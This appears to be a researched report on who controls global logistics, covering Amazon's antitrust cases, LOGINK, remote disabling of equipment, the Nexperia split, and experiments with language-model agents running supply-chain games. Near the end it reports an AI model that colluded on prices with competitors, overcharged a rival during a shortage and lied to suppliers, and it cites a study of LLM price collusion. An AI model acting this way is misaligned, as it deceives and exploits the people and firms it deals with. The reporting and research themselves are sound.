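Amazon sellers can deliver their own orders, hire an independent logistics firm, or pay for Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA), in which Amazon stores, packs and ships the goods. In 2021 Italy's competition authority found that Amazon had made a seller's visibility depend on this choice. The table summarises the findings set out in 95047.it's *AMAZON, MULTA DA UN MILIARDO*.

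| Treatment on Amazon's Italian site | Sellers using FBA | Other sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Prime label, which attracts loyal, high-spending customers | Available | Not available |
| Special sales events such as Prime Day | Open through the Prime label | Closed without it |
| Chance of winning the Buy Box | Higher | Lower |
| Strict performance checks that can lead to suspension | Exempt | Applied |

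The label brings in more customers directly, and it also makes the seller more likely to win the Buy Box, which brings in more. Suppose a seller would make a profit of €100,000 a year with the label and €60,000 without it, before paying for logistics. The seller would pay up to €40,000 a year more for FBA than for an independent warehouse. The warehouse could be cheaper and just as fast and still lose the seller's business, because it could not offer the label.

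The arrangement also made it more expensive to sell elsewhere, because a firm that keeps its stock in Amazon's warehouses has to pay for a second set of warehouses to offer the same range on another site. The authority found that this discouraged sellers from using rival marketplaces, so the tie protected the market position that had allowed Amazon to create it.

Amazon's sellers fit Clayton and colleagues' description of many small targets much better than ASML does. If a single kettle seller disappears from Amazon's search results, the seller may lose most of its business, while Amazon loses little because other sellers' kettles will take its place.

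### The Italian decision and its appeals

The authority fined Amazon €1.128 billion for abusing a dominant position. It also ordered Amazon to give the same sales and visibility benefits to any seller that met fair standards for delivery, and to publish those standards. A trustee was to monitor compliance. The remedy resembles the common-carrier duties that American law imposed on railroads and pipelines, but it also covers placement in rankings.

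Amazon argued in court that the authority had no power to act while the European Commission was investigating the same facts, that it had opened the case too late, and that the fine was too high. On 2 September 2025 an administrative court in Rome upheld the finding of abuse, according to Studio Cataldi's *Abuso di posizione dominante e self-preferencing*. But it struck out a 50% surcharge the authority had added because of Amazon's size, ruling that the authority had not properly justified it. Teleborsa's *Amazon, Antitrust riduce la sanzione a 752,4 milioni di euro* (2026) reports that the authority reduced the fine to €752.4 million in January 2026.

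Both sides have appealed the ruling to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, according to TecnoAndroid's *Amazon vs Antitrust*, which cites the newspaper MF-Milano Finanza. Amazon's point about timing may also matter in other cases. In June 2026, La Repubblica's *Maxi multa contro Amazon* reported that the Constitutional Court would rule in a dispute over a large Amazon fine, which may be a different one. In that dispute, Amazon says the authority missed a 90-day deadline.

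A government with jurisdiction can therefore order a company to change how it allocates access, but the case is still open five years later, and a small seller would probably have given in or gone out of business by then.

### The American case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. Part of their case is similar to Italy's. They allege that Amazon makes sellers use its fulfilment service to qualify for Prime, which makes it more expensive for them to sell elsewhere. They also allege that Amazon punishes sellers for offering lower prices on other sites, either by pushing their products down its search results or by denying them the Buy Box. If this is true, Amazon has used its control over access to its customers to influence prices in other shops, creating what the FTC calls an artificial floor under online prices.

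Amazon denies breaking the law. When the FTC sued, the company said that sellers were free to choose other logistics services, its practices had brought customers lower prices and faster delivery, and the FTC's demands would have the opposite effect. A seller may well prefer FBA on its merits, and a shop has an ordinary commercial reason not to promote offers that are cheaper elsewhere. The court has to decide whether these explanations account for the practices.

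In October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to drop the claims about fulfilment and about a pricing algorithm called Project Nessie (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The FTC has opposed the request. On 4 December economists for each side disagreed in court about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). The judge has refused to delay the trial, which will have no jury. It is due to start on 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*).

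The FTC and 22 states brought a separate suit in August 2026 over Amazon's advertising, another way for sellers to become more visible. They allege that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Sellers could not easily have checked this because only Amazon can see how its software ranks offers and prices advertisements.

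### Directing other companies' drivers

Another Italian dispute concerns who controls a delivery. In 2018 Italy's communications regulator fined three Amazon companies for providing postal services without authorisation. One of them, Amazon Italia Transport, hires local firms to deliver parcels instead of delivering them itself.

In July 2026 Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that Amazon Italia Transport could count as a postal provider even though local firms delivered the parcels. In his view, the company had a decisive influence on how those firms made deliveries and even on how they managed their staff. The local firms only carried the parcels, following Amazon's detailed instructions, according to Help Consumatori's *Amazon e servizi postali, Corte Ue*. His opinion did not bind the court, but on 26 November the court ruled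 that some of the Amazon companies' activities could be postal services, as reported in Help Consumatori's *Amazon Italia, Corte di giustizia Ue*.

The adviser's reasoning would let regulators impose duties on the company that gives the orders, even if it doesn't own the vans. The case also shows that a company can direct a large delivery operation without robots, by writing detailed instructions for other firms' drivers. Those drivers could still refuse, but they would risk losing the contract.

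### LOGINK: seeing cargo without directing it

LOGINK is a logistics data platform that China's transport ministry oversees. It began in Zhejiang province in 2007 and later expanded abroad. The US Maritime Administration says it combines data from Chinese and foreign ports, shipping companies, shippers, foreign logistics networks, public databases and hundreds of thousands of users in China. In a 2024 security advisory, the agency said at least 24 ports worldwide had cooperation agreements with LOGINK.

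The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in 2022 that the LOGINK platform could help the Chinese government find weak points in American supply chains and track US military cargo on commercial ships. It also worried that Chinese firms could use the data against foreign competitors, and that a subsidised platform could drive out commercial ones. Congress has since restricted the Defense Department's dealings with users of LOGINK.

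The cooperation agreements and LOGINK's ability to share data are well established, but it is not clear from the agreements how much data a port sends. The warnings are mostly about what access to the data would make possible. The commission did not document a case in which Chinese officials used LOGINK to delay or divert a foreign shipment.

Even complete data would not let LOGINK's operators move a container. If they could see that a Japanese motor maker had one shipment of magnets at sea and nothing else on order, they would still need a customs officer, a terminal or a shipping line to hold it up. But the information could help an official who grants export licences judge how much to ask for in return.

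Ship movements alone are much less sensitive than cargo data. The IMO is considering a rule that would give coastal states standard position reports free of charge, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Cargo data can also show whose goods are on board and who is waiting for them, which would be far more useful to someone planning to exert pressure.

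### Does anyone combine production, transport and allocation?

Amazon combines transport and allocation in many countries. It can decide which seller's offer a customer sees, store the goods, and direct the van that delivers them. But it makes relatively little of what it sells and depends on other companies for most ocean shipping. Its leverage is mainly over firms that need access to its customers, and it has little over governments that need magnets, grain or fuel.

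The Chinese state has broader holdings. Its firms make nearly all the world's rare-earth magnets, its officials decide who gets export licences for many of them, and the state-owned company COSCO runs one of the largest container fleets and has stakes in foreign ports. LOGINK could supply some of the information needed to use these holdings together. But separate ministries and companies run them, COSCO's foreign terminals have to obey local law, and shippers can use other carriers, such as Maersk and the Swiss-based line MSC. China therefore has parts of all three kinds of control across borders, but no single system that can direct them.

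Of the layers of automation, the software that ranks sellers and plans orders comes closest to giving its operator broad leverage. It already makes decisions for huge numbers of firms, and the operator can change those decisions without buying trucks. Ports are harder to replace than software, but only a small minority are automated, and no single company runs them all. But most planning software works for the company that bought it, within limits that company sets, so a vendor would have to override its own customers to ration anyone's supplies.

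## Equipment abroad: remote disabling against seizure

Most of the ports, warehouses and vehicles in a global logistics network would be in countries that its controller does not govern. Those countries could seize them, as the United States and Britain seized Dutch ships in their harbours in 1918. If the controller could switch the machines off from abroad, the host country might gain nothing by seizing them. The evidence on this is thin, because the largest recent seizure was of aircraft that the owners could not switch off, and the best-known case of remote locking involved a few stolen farm machines.

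### The aircraft Russia kept

About 500 foreign-owned aircraft worth more than $10 billion were in Russia when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to an industry estimate in City AM's *High Court rules aircraft lenders can recover loss*. Most belonged to leasing companies, which buy aircraft and rent them to airlines. Foreign lessors owned 87 of the 183 aircraft that Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, was flying in December 2021, according to Aviation News Online.

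Western sanctions forced many lessors to end their contracts, and they asked for their aircraft back. From 10 March Russia banned the export of aircraft and engines. Bermuda, where owners had registered many of the aircraft, suspended their airworthiness certificates. *Billions up in the air*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that Russia responded by putting the aircraft on its own register and issuing its own certificates. On 22 March the Russian transport minister said that the country had transferred almost 800 aircraft to its register and insured them with a Russian company. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) says Russia detained more than 400 foreign-leased aircraft. The minister's figure is probably higher because it included aircraft that Russian companies owned but had registered abroad.

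Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts to Russian airlines in March 2022, so the airlines bought parts through intermediaries in other countries and took some from grounded aircraft. This kept a large fleet in service. In June 2025, most of the 147 aircraft in a London insurance case were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

According to the summary of the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the aircraft in the case and 16 spare engines were insured for over $4.5 billion. The court ruled broadly for the lessors, so their war-risk insurers had to pay. The Irish company AerCap recorded a $2.7 billion loss in 2022 and has recovered nearly $2.5 billion from insurance, according to Atlas Magazine's *Leasing companies win lawsuit over aircraft stranded in Russia* (2025). Insurance reduced the owners' losses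 but did not return the aircraft.

Although the lessors owned the aircraft and had contracts to enforce, Russia had the aircraft on its territory, pilots to fly them and engineers who knew how to maintain them. A remote lock would have been much harder for those engineers to deal with than a shortage of parts.

### Farm machines locked after a theft

In spring 2022 Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines from a dealership for the American manufacturer John Deere. They moved some more than 700 miles to Chechnya and found that the combine harvesters would not start, because someone had locked them remotely. This account comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman, cited in a CNN report carried by CTV News.

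DW found some support for this account. The dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook, and the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines were also stolen, commented that the machines had been remotely locked. But The Drive (2022) points out that the reports do not say who locked the Deere machines. The evidence for the theft is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for the locking is weaker, and it is unknown how long the lock held. According to World Agri-Tech's *Russian ag equipment theft in Ukraine thwarted* (2022), CNN's source said that the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could sell the harvesters for parts anyway.

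The dealer gave up almost nothing by locking the stolen machines, because it had already lost them. A threat to lock seized equipment is easy to believe for the same reason, but less so when paying customers are using the equipment, because the company would lose their business. A government whose ports had stopped would also have more to gain from breaking the lock than the thieves in Chechnya did.

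### Norway's bus test

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the system that controls the battery and power supply, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates.

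Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said that the bus's data link has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval and do not affect the control systems. Part of this denial is beside the point, because Ruter had not claimed that anyone could steer the bus from China. But the companies do disagree about whether the link reaches systems the bus needs to run.

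British officials came closer to Ruter's view. They concluded that a remote shutdown was technically possible but found no evidence that anyone had attempted one, according to the Turkish report *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi* (DonanımHaber). Garages install the updates for Yutong buses in Britain, according to a government letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). Denmark's largest public transport company, Movia, commissioned an audit in September 2026 that gave Yutong top marks on several benchmarks, including its management of software updates, according to *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* (The Straits Times).

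### Chinese-made port cranes

Nearly 80% of the cranes that load and unload container ships in American ports come from ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company (Schuler, 2024, *House Committee Warns of Chinese Cranes Threat to U.S. Port Security*). Two House of Representatives committees investigated the cranes for a year and found that some had cellular modems that the ports had not requested and the contracts did not mention. The committees also concluded that ZPMC had pressed port operators for remote access and that many had given in, according to The Watch (2024).

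The committees called the modems a significant security weakness but said the modems' purpose was to collect data on how the equipment was used. According to The Record, the committees' public report does not specify what kind of modems they were. There is also a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

ZPMC told the committees that it was not responsible for installing the modems, according to the Houston Herald. Its lawyers added that Chinese law required Beijing's approval before it could answer Congress directly. In a company filing, ZPMC denied posing a threat to American security, The Blaze reported. If the company needs Beijing's approval to answer Congress, it probably could not refuse an order from Beijing to stop a crane.

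### Does maintenance access show intent?

Manufacturers have ordinary reasons to want remote access, such as finding a fault or correcting software without sending an engineer. Movia pointed out that remote updates are common in Western electric vehicles too. Ruter's test showed that remote access could reach important functions, and the crane inquiry showed that a manufacturer had pressed for it. Neither Ruter nor the inquiry published evidence of a plan to disable anything, such as a hidden shutdown command or an instruction from the Chinese government.

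electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that the systems in the Yutong bus were not well concealed, as one would expect if someone had meant to hide a way of disabling it. This is some evidence about the designers' intentions, but a government that wanted to stop the buses could use an open maintenance channel just as well as a hidden one. Its intentions could also change much faster than a port could replace its cranes. It therefore makes sense for operators to limit the access whatever they believe about the manufacturer's motives.

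### Nexperia: a company in two halves

The chipmaker Nexperia shows what can happen when two states each take control of the part of a company on their own soil. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and electronics. Most of its silicon wafers come from factories in Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, which they package and test. About 70% of shipments used to come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

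On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister issued an order that let him block decisions harmful to Nexperia's production or knowledge. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), he says that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money, technology and equipment to an outside company that Zhang controlled. The minister denies taking over Nexperia, and his order did not restrict normal production or exports.

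The next day several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with company disputes. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has lost most of the votes, according to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website.

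On 4 October China began requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, much as it had for rare-earth magnets. Slow and uncertain licensing left Nexperia's customers short of chips, and some had to stop production. The Chinese subsidiary then declared itself independent, and headquarters stopped sending it wafers, saying the subsidiary had not paid for them, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). Jacobs's *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* reports that the Chinese managers accused headquarters of deleting their email accounts and restricting their access to computer systems. If this is true, headquarters tried a mild form of remote disabling, and it did not bring the subsidiary back under control.

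| Period | Who controlled headquarters and the European factories | Who controlled the Chinese plants | Flow between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 30 September 2025 | Zhang | Zhang | Wafers went to China for packaging |
| October 2025 | Interim managers and court appointees; the minister could block some decisions | Local managers; Chinese officials controlled exports | Wafer deliveries stopped |
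| From 19 November 2025 | Interim managers and court appointees; the minister had suspended his order | Local managers; Chinese officials were approving exports | Still broken |
| November 2026 | Interim managers and court appointees | Local managers, who now buy Chinese wafers | Still broken |

China got part of what it wanted. To help the negotiations, the minister suspended his order after the United States and China announced a deal to resume exports and Chinese officials began approving them. But he could not restore Wingtech's votes, because an independent court had taken them away.

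Each half has since tried to replace the other. The Chinese subsidiary began looking for other wafers in late 2025 and reached trial production with Chinese ones in July and August 2026. Its chief executive now says its local supply chain covers everything from design to manufacturing, although the subsidiary is still moving existing products to the new wafers, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). Headquarters has planned a $300 million expansion in Malaysia. Carmakers had found ways around the shortage by March 2026, according to *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) by the law firm CMS, and competitors have probably taken some of Nexperia's customers.

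The ownership dispute remains unresolved. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (about €1 billion) in a Chinese court, which has frozen some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, its founder Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

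Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 93% lower than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Some of the drop is probably an accounting effect, since a company normally excludes the sales of a subsidiary it no longer controls. Even so, China's export controls helped the Chinese government's bargaining position much more than they helped Wingtech.

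### How much would a remote lock be worth?

The value of a remote lock depends mostly on how long the host needs to get round it. Suppose a port loses $10 million a day when its cranes stop. If its engineers need 60 days to run the cranes without the manufacturer's software, the port would pay up to $600 million to unlock them immediately. If the engineers have practised and need only five, it would pay at most $50 million. A host can therefore reduce the controller's leverage before any threat by stocking spare parts and training staff.

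A controller that openly disabled a port's cranes would lose its income from that port, and probably from others too, because every customer with the same cranes would have a reason to disconnect them. Remote disabling would then be less useful everywhere else. Ruter began adding firewalls and tightening its purchasing rules after a test that showed only a theoretical risk. It can also delay signals to a bus so that its staff can inspect an update before it arrives.

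The risk of remote disabling does not necessarily drive buyers away. Yutong earned more abroad than in China for the first time in 2025, and Singapore is due to add 100 Yutong buses to its public fleet from the end of 2026. Singapore's transport authority says its existing Yutong buses cannot receive remote updates. Customers may keep buying cheap machines from a supplier they distrust if they can control the connection themselves.

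Controlling the connection may become harder. Ruter found its Yutong bus easy to isolate because its systems had few links with one another. The experts it consulted compared current buses to a car from 2016, and they expect the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. A driver can still operate a disconnected bus, but many of the driverless vehicles that move containers around automated terminals have no cab. If their control software stopped, the terminal would need replacement software or other vehicles.

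Even a host that can run every machine on its soil may not have a working supply chain. An aircraft is useful by itself, at least until it needs parts, but a wafer factory needs a packaging plant, and a port needs ships. Nexperia's two halves made simple chips and could turn to existing suppliers, yet they took months to start replacing each other. If a controller's network crossed fifty countries, no single host could seize enough of it to run it, and this might protect the controller more than its locks would. Several hosts could reassemble more of the network, but they would have to agree on who received the output.

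A lock is more likely to deter seizure while a government is still receiving good service, because the government would lose that service by taking the machines. If the controller has already cut the country off, the machines are idle anyway, so the government has little to lose by seizing them and having its engineers try to bypass the lock.

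## Experiments: AI agents running supply chains

A controller that kept others from taking over its machines would still have to run them well. Firms and governments come to depend on a supply network because it delivers goods more cheaply or reliably than they could themselves. A network that often misdelivered goods would lose its customers before its controller could use their dependence as leverage. Economists have long doubted that a single decision-maker could direct so many flows of goods. Recent experiments have tested this on a very small scale, using language models.

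### Hayek's objection

Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central direction in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could get the information, because it changes constantly and is scattered among millions of people who often can't put it into words. For example, a shipping agent knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and a warehouse manager knows of a surplus that could cover a gap in supplies.

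In a market, these people do not have to report what they know. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why. A planner would have to find out who uses tin, how badly each user needs it and what each could use instead.

A controller needs little of this knowledge just to cut off a country's fuel, but it needs much more to ration goods so precisely that one target gives in while everyone else stays well supplied. If the controller replaced prices with its own allocation decisions, it would lose much of the information that prices carried.

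### The reply from AI

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that a company can copy and move, and it lets one decision-maker process far more data at once. They point out that retailers began centralising decisions decades ago. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. By 1991 Walmart had a system that automatically generated each store's replenishment orders.

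Their model compares two arrangements. Either local managers own their sites, or headquarters owns them all. A manager who owns a café can keep earning from it if talks with headquarters fail, so she has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Headquarters can make the sites work better together, but only those it has the capacity to process. Central ownership is more efficient if

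*g* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here *N* is the number of sites and *K* is the number headquarters can process. The coordination gain, *g*, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the sites together. The last term, *a*, is the share of that effort's value the manager could get alone.

Suppose there are 100 sites and *a* is 0.2. If headquarters can process only 25 of them, central ownership is better under the formula once coordination makes effort 4.8 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, the threshold falls to 1.2 times. Central ownership may also be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. These results assume that the managers' knowledge can be transferred. If it can't, local ownership is better in the model.

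The model is about efficiency, but it also describes a shift in bargaining power. The manager loses her outside option when headquarters takes over both the site and her knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a hub can withhold access to a whole network, while a manager can withhold only her own assets. The hub's threat is similar to the joint threats in the economic models, except that here the dependence comes from an arrangement that made everyone more productive.

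Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local, but they regard most of these cases as exceptions that will cover a shrinking share of the economy. People still do better than AI at some physical tasks and in rare cases with little data. Even in an economy run entirely by AI, a local system could react faster than a distant one and keep working when the connection failed. Governments may also require decentralisation through competition law, limits on moving data abroad, or rules that put a licensed human in charge.

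One of their qualifications, that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, matters more for coercion. A controller that cut off a large country would create turbulence, and its software would have very little data on what happens next.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Distribution Game, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at MIT, has taught generations of management students why supply chains are hard to run. Its four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next stage up, but only the retailer sees what customers buy. Orders and deliveries take time to arrive, and players pay for unsold stock and unfilled orders.

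Suppose customers start buying eight cases of beer a week instead of four. The retailer runs low and orders ten, to meet the new demand and rebuild its stock. The wholesaler then orders 14, and the distributor orders 20. Beer is slow to arrive, so players order more, forgetting what is already on its way, and weeks later they have far too much. The *bullwhip effect* is this growth in order swings from one stage to the next.

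In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, a 2025 article for Harvard Business Review, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of a language model. Their best setup had costs 67% lower than those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates who had played under the same conditions. A longer version of the study, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), reports an 80% reduction with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, though the main text and the results table name different versions of the model.

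The researchers varied the model, the limits on its orders, the information it received and the wording of its instructions. The table shows average total costs in dollars over 20 weeks.

| Setup | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| Agents see current customer demand | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
| Agents have a fixed budget | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
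| Reworded instructions | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |
| Current demand and a budget | Not reported | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |

The choice of model affected costs most. GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four, had costs more than twice the students' average of $3,207. A budget helped every model because it stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but newer models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Rewording raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22% and Qwen's by 70% in Long and colleagues' table, although they call its effect negligible for advanced models.

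The human average also makes the AI agents look better by comparison, because a few student teams did terribly, although the researchers left out one whose costs exceeded $200,000. The median team spent $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick did without help. Even the setup behind the 67% figure did worse than four of the 11 teams in the average. Qwen's best average cost, $652, was lower than every team's. The students had no budget limit and only the retailer could see customer demand, so the most favourable comparisons give the AI agents advantages that the students lacked.

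### Unreliability that grows along the chain

Long and colleagues found that AI agents' costs varied widely across 30 runs of the same 25-week game. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in its worst run, while Qwen's averaged $1,585 and reached $2,847. Demand, instructions and rules were identical in every run, so the differences between runs came from the agents' own decisions.

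The retailer's orders varied little between runs, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and the factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week, because an odd order in week 5 changes everyone's stock in week 8. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. It appeared even when customers bought four cases every week.

They explain it with a simplified model in which each stage forecasts demand and orders enough to bring its stock up to a target. Random variation in one stage's decisions enters the next stage's forecast, and its variance grows at each step by a factor of at least

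1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*²/(2 − *λ*).

The target is *θ* times forecast weekly demand, and *λ* is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order. With a target of three weeks' demand and a weight of 0.2, the factor is 2.6 per step, so noise in the retailer's decisions would have more than 17 times the variance at the factory, three steps up. Real supply chains can have many more than four stages, but they also have people who would question an absurd order.

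Asking a model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, so repeated answers shared the same mistakes.

### What further training changed

The researchers then trained Qwen on simulated games. They ran groups of games, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make orders that had worked better than average more likely. All four stages shared one model during training, but afterwards each copy received only its own stage's information. The average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of the worst run from $2,847 to $1,353.

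When a separate model was trained for each stage on that stage's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent firms would normally train their agents this way, so the result seems to support central control. However, the best version of the shared training also based each order's reward only on the later costs of the stage that placed it. The gain from shared training therefore seems to come largely from pooling the experience of all four stages in one model, and less from rewarding agents for lowering costs across the whole chain.

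Once trained, the model needed no central coordinator. A group of firms could pay for the training together and each run its own copy, which would give them most of the benefit without letting anyone else place their orders. A vendor would have leverage over them only if it could withdraw the model or change it remotely.

A budget improved reliability nearly as much as training did, and was much simpler. It cut the untrained model's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. But the researchers set the budget at twice total customer demand, a figure a real manager would not know in advance. A budget that was too tight would stop an agent from responding to a real shortage.

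### Sharing information between stages

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the game in which weekly demand is a random number from zero to eight. It compared teams of older models with teams of reasoning models, and also tested teams of older models with a single reasoning model placed at each stage in turn.

A single better agent upstream lowered its own costs but raised the total for the chain. It reacted more cleverly to misleading orders, but its reactions misled the other agents. When all agents could see each other's stocks and unfilled orders, order swings shrank in every setup, and a team of only reasoning models had the lowest total cost. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), sharing stock data also reduced the bullwhip effect among human players in a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue,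 but did not end it.

In Long and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, stock data gave the agents little benefit and often made the swings worse. The two games differ in demand, models and instructions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. A controller could not assume that collecting more data from its customers would make its software run their supplies better.

### Would a simple rule do as well?

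Under the order-up-to rule, a common formula for reordering stock, a company orders enough to bring its stock on hand and on the way, minus the orders it has yet to fill, up to a target. Long and colleagues noticed that the newer models often used this rule, but they did not report how an ordinary program following it would have scored. Some of the AI agents' advantage over students may therefore come from knowing a textbook formula.

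In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the AI agents produced a statistically significant bullwhip effect, but a simple rule that tracked recent demand did not. Demand in the game has a variance of about 6.7, and a stage that repeated each order it received would have the same order variance. The median order variance for the team of GPT-5 agents was 13.9, or 11.9 when they shared information.

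Language models do better when conditions change. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,320 problems in which a shop orders one product while demand shifts and deliveries are sometimes lost. A standard rule scored 0.445, a language model 0.494, and a model that could see and override the rule's recommendation 0.538. The model accounted for swimwear selling in summer and detected when an order had gone missing, but it lost track of goods in transit and sometimes treated random variation as a trend.

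Baek and colleagues also gave three of these problems to 69 people in a classroom.

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the rule's advice | 0.466 |
| AI agent, with the rule's advice | 0.482 |
| AI agent, with a person giving general guidance every few weeks | 0.464 |
| Person, with advice from both | 0.534 |

People helped when they made the final decision, often by spotting a lost order that the AI agent had missed, but not when they only gave general guidance. This supports Hayek to some extent, though the people had no private local knowledge in this game and a stronger model might notice the lost order itself. For now, a controller that removed people so they couldn't disobey would also lose some of their corrections.

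Another approach is to have a model write the rule and let an ordinary program apply it. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a rule that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. (OR is operations research, the mathematics of such decisions.) The rule estimates how much usable stock will be left just before a new order arrives, and orders more if that estimate is uncertain. If the target is 100 and the estimate is 40, a known rule would order 60. If demand has been erratic, the new rule might treat the 40 as 30 and order 70. A fixed formula is very easy to copy, and it gives the same answer every time, which removes the run-to-run variation that Long and colleagues found.

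### When AI agents compete

Beer Game players are partners, so a shortage at one stage tends to hurt them all, whereas rivals can profit from each other's shortages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in their instructions affected how high prices went. The firms had no suppliers to choose between, so the experiment could not test whether an agent would try to keep rivals from getting an input they needed.

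Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs a game in which agents manage rival vending machines and can email and trade with one another. In early 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price agreement with its competitors and sold goods at a large mark-up to one that had run out. In a version without rivals, the model tried to get a discount by falsely telling suppliers that it bought only from them. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

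An operator that gave AI agents such a goal might therefore find them exploiting customers' shortages without being told to. But the agent in the vending game exploited a shortage it had not caused. To cause one, it would have needed control over the other machine's suppliers.

### From a game to world trade

The Beer Game has one product and a single chain, with fixed rules and no prices, strikes or shipwrecks. Its players also have no reason to lie about their stock. A controller's customers would have a reason as soon as they feared coercion, because the controller could demand more from a country that seemed about to run out. They could hide reserves, exaggerate their needs or disconnect their sensors. British officials learned to discount inflated requests during the First World War, but those requests came from departments on their own side.

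Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably play the Beer Game better, but their results would still be weak evidence of whether they could keep thousands of connected supply chains running during a crisis.

Excellent planning gives a company no leverage if its rivals can run the same model. The best model in the Beer Game has about 4 billion parameters, is free to download, and can run on a good laptop. A port that disliked its vendor's terms could install a competitor's copy, much as companies can already choose between several vendors of planning software. The vendor's records of the port's past traffic would be harder to replace, and the connections to other firms' systems and the cranes that accept only the vendor's commands would be harder still.

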